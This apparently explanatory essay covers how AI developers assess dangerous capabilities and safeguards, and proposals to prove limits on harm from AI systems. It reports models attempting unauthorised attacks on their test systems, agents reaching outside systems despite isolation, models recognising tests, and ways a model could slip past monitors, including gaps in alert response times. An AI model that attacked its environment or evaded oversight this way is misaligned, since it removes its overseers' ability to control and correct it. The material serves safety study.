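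On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

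One genuine success at elicitation shows that a model has an ability, just as one counterexample shows that a neural network fails to meet a requirement. But no number of failed attempts can show that the model lacks the ability, because someone else might still succeed.

OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give wider access to people defending computer systems.

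### Relying on safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model could do serious harm, it has to argue that safeguards will prevent that harm. OpenAI considered the danger that people would misuse Astra and the danger that the model would take unauthorised actions on its own.

In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With refusals alone, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts against Astra would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

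OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but 100 such tests without an attempted attack would rule out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the model did not recognise the tests and behave better because of it.

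Monitoring has to catch dangerous behavior that training does not prevent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's internal activity at every token and sends possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they must pause the activity. A dangerous action that takes less than an hour could therefore be over before they intervene, unless another safeguard stops it. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

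OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that agents under test reached outside systems in July 2026. A bound that assumed isolation therefore did not hold. The company now combines several layers of protection and trains frontier models without live internet access. But a single cause can defeat several layers at once, just as it can disable several of a reactor's emergency pumps. For example, a model that stopped writing down its intentions might get past more than one monitor.

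In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

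The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set limits beyond which training cannot continue. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for weaknesses in it, and any of the senior reviewers could veto the run. The developer would have a plan for immediately pausing every run that depended on the safety case if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermined it.

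Safeguards of this kind can stop a release even when a model's capabilities have not changed much. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi cites an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems and reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and staying within its authorised task.

OpenAI has since engaged four outside organisations to examine its safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The strong tests are another elicitation problem, so a negative result will again depend on assuming that a better search would not have found more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good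 Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they will not have the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants to base the thresholds on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity does not require anyone to bring out a dangerous ability, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that it does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

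## Advanced AI: the proposal to prove a limit on harm

Failing to elicit harmful behavior from a model does not show that the model is safe, so some researchers want developers to define harm mathematically and prove a limit on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. The paper notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

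### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

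Suppose a small electricity grid can supply 400 kilowatts, and a learned controller decides which electric cars charge and when. Each charger draws 7 kilowatts, and everything else on the grid draws at most 200. If n cars are charging, the world model is

demand ≤ 200 + 7n.

The specification is that demand never exceeds 400 kilowatts. With 28 cars charging, demand is at most 396 kilowatts, but with 29 it could reach 403. A verifier that blocks every schedule with more than 28 cars therefore guarantees that the specification is met, whichever cars the controller chooses.

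Without a world model, engineers can prove only statements about a network's inputs and outputs, such as the ten requirements for ACAS Xu. To show that aircraft would not collide, Bak and Tran also needed a model of how the aircraft move. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, they require it to overestimate the danger if feasible.

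The guarantee does not have to be absolute. The verifier may instead give a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases. Engineers can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

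(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose the chance that other demand on the small grid exceeds 200 kilowatts is at most one in 100,000 in any half-hour. The probability that the guarantee holds is then at least 99.95% for a day, but about 84% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving some systems for a limited time, then shutting them down or switching them to a safe mode unless they pass verification again.

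### Grading each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
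| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures; 8: a partial check with a known limit on what remains unchecked; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

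They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a precise model of the sensors and a rougher one of the people nearby. But if a proof is about a simulator that nobody understands, it is only as trustworthy as the simulator, even if the proof itself has no errors.

### Why proponents think it is feasible

A proof can be hard to find and still be easy to check. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes only one multiplication. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. An untrusted AI could therefore write the proof, and people would need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

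AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test using Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and by 2022 a Meta system had reached 82.6%. Language models could also help write the world model as a readable program for experts to audit.

The third reason for optimism is that developers do not need to prove anything about the whole network. A gatekeeper, a program that blocks any output it cannot verify, can protect people even if the AI remains opaque. Like the monitors that guard learned controllers, a gatekeeper needs a backup that can take over safely if the main system has to stop.

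Human behaviour is hard to predict, but the world model can allow for a range of behaviour, and the proof must then hold across that whole range. In the grid example, the model allows for households using anything up to 200 kilowatts.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate understanding of the world. This argument has a gap, because an attacker needs to understand only the part of the world that matters to one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan that could cause the harm.

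### Computers that refuse to run unproved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They expect a hostile AI to find the weakness in any system that nobody has proved safe.

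Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the hardware checks the proof before running the program. They would extend such checks to chip factories, drones and laboratory equipment. If a terrorist then wanted to release an engineered virus, the design software would not produce it, the processors would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesis machine would not make the sequence without a proof of safety.

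They expected most powerful programs of this kind to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seemed "far too messy" to verify easily. An AI would discover a useful method and then turn it into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example. A network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool wrote out its method in Python. Researchers then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

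Addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification. Nobody knows whether the ability to give good legal advice, for example, has a similarly short description.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticised both papers. Its main objection, which Parnas had made earlier, was that a proof about a model establishes properties only of that model.

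He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but the tool could not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a computer failure caused by a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

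Dickson also argued that many of the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he wrote, researchers would need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

Even a perfect model would need accurate initial conditions, meaning the state of the world at the start of the calculation. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes, and it still would not show what the brain was doing at a given moment.

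Dickson accepted that AI could help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would supply the missing models and measurements soon enough. Outsiders would also find it hard to rely on proofs about physical machines. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but cannot easily confirm that the machine on the bench matches the one the proof describes.

### Omohundro's reply

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. Engineers do not need to verify every possible system, he wrote, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on physics and experiments. Researchers are translating some of these models into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer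 can check.

Other commenters questioned both arguments. One pointed out that engineers usually rely on measurements and on approximations suited to a particular job, because they cannot calculate most things from fundamental physics. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure.

Another commenter thought design could solve only part of the problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

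Omohundro explained that his main aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, for example by proving that a computer cannot leak its secret keys. This is a much narrower aim than proving that an AI will always behave well, so he and Dickson disagree less than they appear to in their papers. A critic of Dickson's essay similarly pointed out that one of the proposals, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, does not require a simulation of the human body. But such a machine could still make a harmful sequence that is not on its list of known pathogens.

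### The objections on a narrow task and an open one

Dickson's first three objections have very different force for a system that balances a small grid and one that gives advice to the public.

| Objection | Balancing a small grid | Giving general advice |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is about a model | The model has a few quantities, and a meter can show when it is wrong | Nobody has an adequate model of what readers will do with the advice |
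| The physical and biological detail is unavailable | The specification needs little of it | Harm may depend on the reader's body, state of mind and circumstances |
| Nobody can measure the initial conditions well enough | The operator can measure demand and count the chargers | The system knows mainly what the user chooses to reveal |

The objection about models still applies to the grid. If a cold evening raises other demand to 260 kilowatts, 28 charging cars bring the total to 456 and the grid fails, even though the proof was valid. But the operator can base the 200-kilowatt limit on other demand on years of records, monitor demand continuously and disconnect the chargers if demand rises too far. Omohundro's reply works well here because engineers can design every charger to disconnect when signalled. A national grid with millions of devices would be far harder to model, and attackers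 might falsify its measurements.

A good understanding of physics does not help much with general advice, because nobody can use it to calculate whether a sentence will lead someone to stop taking a medicine. Engineers also cannot redesign the person reading the advice, as they could a charger.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They recognise that this would require a very detailed world model and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. If the developer replaces harm with something easier to measure, such as user complaints, a capable system may find ways to avoid complaints while still giving harmful advice.

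A developer could still prove something narrower about the chatbot, for example that it cannot send money or change a prescription. Such a guarantee would limit what the chatbot can do directly, but not what it can persuade a person to do.

### Proofs from inside a learned model

A gatekeeper leaves the network unexplained. Other researchers are trying to prove limits on a network's own behaviour using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how the network calculates its answers.

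In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and each started training from a different random point. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

They found that the models solve the task in two steps. Attention first gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one lower. The models then copy the numbers they attend to, so they usually output the largest. In the list 28, 28, 28, 30, for example, the 30 gets about 80% of the attention.

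The researchers used this explanation to prove lower limits on each model's accuracy. The table shows averages for three kinds of proof.

| Kind of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the main parts of the model separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |

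The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it replaces each list with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers. Increasing the length of the list from four numbers to five would multiply the number of calculations by about 80 in the first proof and about 1.6 in the second.

The shortest proof gives the loosest bound because the explanation does not account for everything in the model. The unexplained part looks like noise, and the proof has to assume it takes the values that would reduce accuracy most. Removing one technique for tightening this calculation lowered the proved accuracy from 70.2% to 34.9%. Gross and colleagues found evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test whether an explanation of a network is good.

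Noise becomes a bigger problem as networks grow. Suppose each of 100 components adds an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof that cannot rule out the worst combination has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of errors as a key challenge, because it can make a bound useless even when the actual noise is small.

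These proofs avoid Dickson's objection about models of the world because they concern only the network and its inputs. They also had an exact specification, that the network should output the largest number in the list, and a system that gives advice has no such specification. The proofs guarantee a minimum average accuracy but don't limit the harm from any one mistake. A model with a proved accuracy of 95.31% could still be wrong on about 787,000 of the possible lists.

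### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. Under the original 2024 plan, some teams would develop mathematical tools, others would use machine learning to build a gatekeeper, and the rest would apply it to tasks such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

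ARIA chose nine teams for the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects, SAGEflex, aims to use many learned controllers to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from adopting such controllers.

ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part of the plan in November 2025 and later moved the £18 million meant for it to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary capabilities anyway. He also thought he would probably have selected none of the teams applying for the money.

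ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications, although it let existing projects finish. It had hoped to show that releasing powerful AI behind a gatekeeper was much safer than releasing it as a general chatbot. But a gatekeeper cannot limit the harm from a model that anyone can run without it, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

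Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA had an encouraging precedent from about a decade earlier, when an American military research programme built verified software components, including the core of an operating system. The components held up when experts tried to break into machines that used them, including a piloted helicopter. Such proofs took people so much work that few projects could use them, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce that work. On a newer version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build secure software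 in eight-week cycles, after which another team will attack it.

ARIA has so far reported only preparatory results from physical applications. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA has not reported that any of these projects has proved a limit on harm for a working system.

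### AI-written proofs for Signal

Google DeepMind produced stronger evidence that AI can write long proofs about real software. In late 2026, its researchers used AI agents to verify code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* in Tom's Hardware, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematics of the encryption. They wrote another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program follows its specification, and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. Earlier projects of this kind took years.

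According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, the Signal project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. The agents found no new flaws in those parts. When the researchers tried the method on older versions of Signal, the proof failed because of flaws that Signal had since fixed, which suggests that the method can detect real errors. One of the researchers told *Wired* there was still "a long distance to go" before they could verify all the world's software.

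This success supports Omohundro's claim about infrastructure much more than the hope of proving that general advice is safe. Engineers can describe a processor's instructions and the rules of an encryption protocol exactly, so the agents did not need the biological models that Dickson considered out of reach. The agents also helped write the specifications, and a specification could contain a mistake even if the proof is correct. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.
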